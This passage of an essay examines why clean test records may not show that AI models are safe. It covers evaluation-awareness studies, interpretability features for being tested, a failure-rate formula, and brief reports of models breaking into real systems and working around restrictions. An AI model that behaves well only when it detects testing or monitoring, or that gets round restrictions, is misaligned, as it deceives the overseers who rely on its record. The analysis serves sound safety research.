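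*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, came closer to identifying something an inspector could measure. Training a model on bad answers in one narrow subject can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. The researchers found an internal feature, associated with toxic characters, that helped predict whether a model would do this. A developer might monitor this feature as a mechanic measures a crack, but nobody has a law for how the feature grows or knows a level below which the model is safe.

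Interpretability can therefore identify some causes of failure, but it doesn't yet provide a physics of failure. It can strengthen confidence that a developer has fixed a particular fault, but relying on a short record without failures would require showing that the model has no other serious faults, which interpretability can't yet do. Ziosi and colleagues see a wider problem, that AI is changing too fast for a stable scientific consensus on its risks to form.

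### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them. A clean test record would then show how the model behaves in tests, but might reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. Jet engine tests don't have this problem, because an engine on a test stand responds to a bird strike as it would in flight if the conditions match.

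By 2025, models could recognise many tests. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given a random test and a random piece of real use, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both the model and the people did better on agents' work than on ordinary chats.

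Those models were asked directly, and a model may not consider whether it is in a test unless someone asks. Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, found that the model mentioned the subject unprompted in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. The rate of recognition could be higher, because a model might recognize a test without writing that it has.

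A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model never misbehaves in a test it recognises, and that it recognises a fraction w of n tests. Only the others can reveal a fault, so after n clean tests the upper bound on its failure rate elsewhere is

3/(n(1 − w)).

After 10,000 clean tests, this is 1 in 2,900 if w, the share of tests the model recognises, is 13%. That is barely worse than if the model recognised none. If w is 99%, it is 1 in 33. The calculation assumes that the tests the model doesn't recognise are otherwise like the rest. If the most dangerous scenarios are also the most contrived, the model may recognise nearly all of them, even if it recognises few tests overall.

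Interpretability has helped researchers investigate whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers found features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented being in a test. When they suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Developers can use the same method to look for this effect, but they can suppress only the features they have found.

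In the break-ins at Anthropic, the models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for a test. Mythos 5 might have stopped if it had concluded that the internet was real. Training a model to be less likely to suspect that it is being tested could therefore make it safer in real use. That training would not be enough by itself, because Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway.

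One reply to the whole problem is that developers don't have to rely on tests alone, because behaviour in real use is also evidence. If a model sometimes mistakes real work for a test, or the reverse, its record in real use already includes the consequences. Developers can also use what they see there to improve their tests, as OpenAI describes doing with a model that can work on a task for a long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI says that lessons from deployment can improve its tests and safeguards before more people get access. The two October incidents also support this reply, because both were discovered during ordinary coding work.

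Evidence from real use covers only the tools and permissions that people have already given the model, and it includes a failure only if someone noticed it. A model that behaved well whenever it detected monitoring could build a clean record in any workplace where it could see the monitoring. OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. A model might recognise those tests too, so the company would still need to compare the results with logs of real work, kept where the model cannot see or change them.
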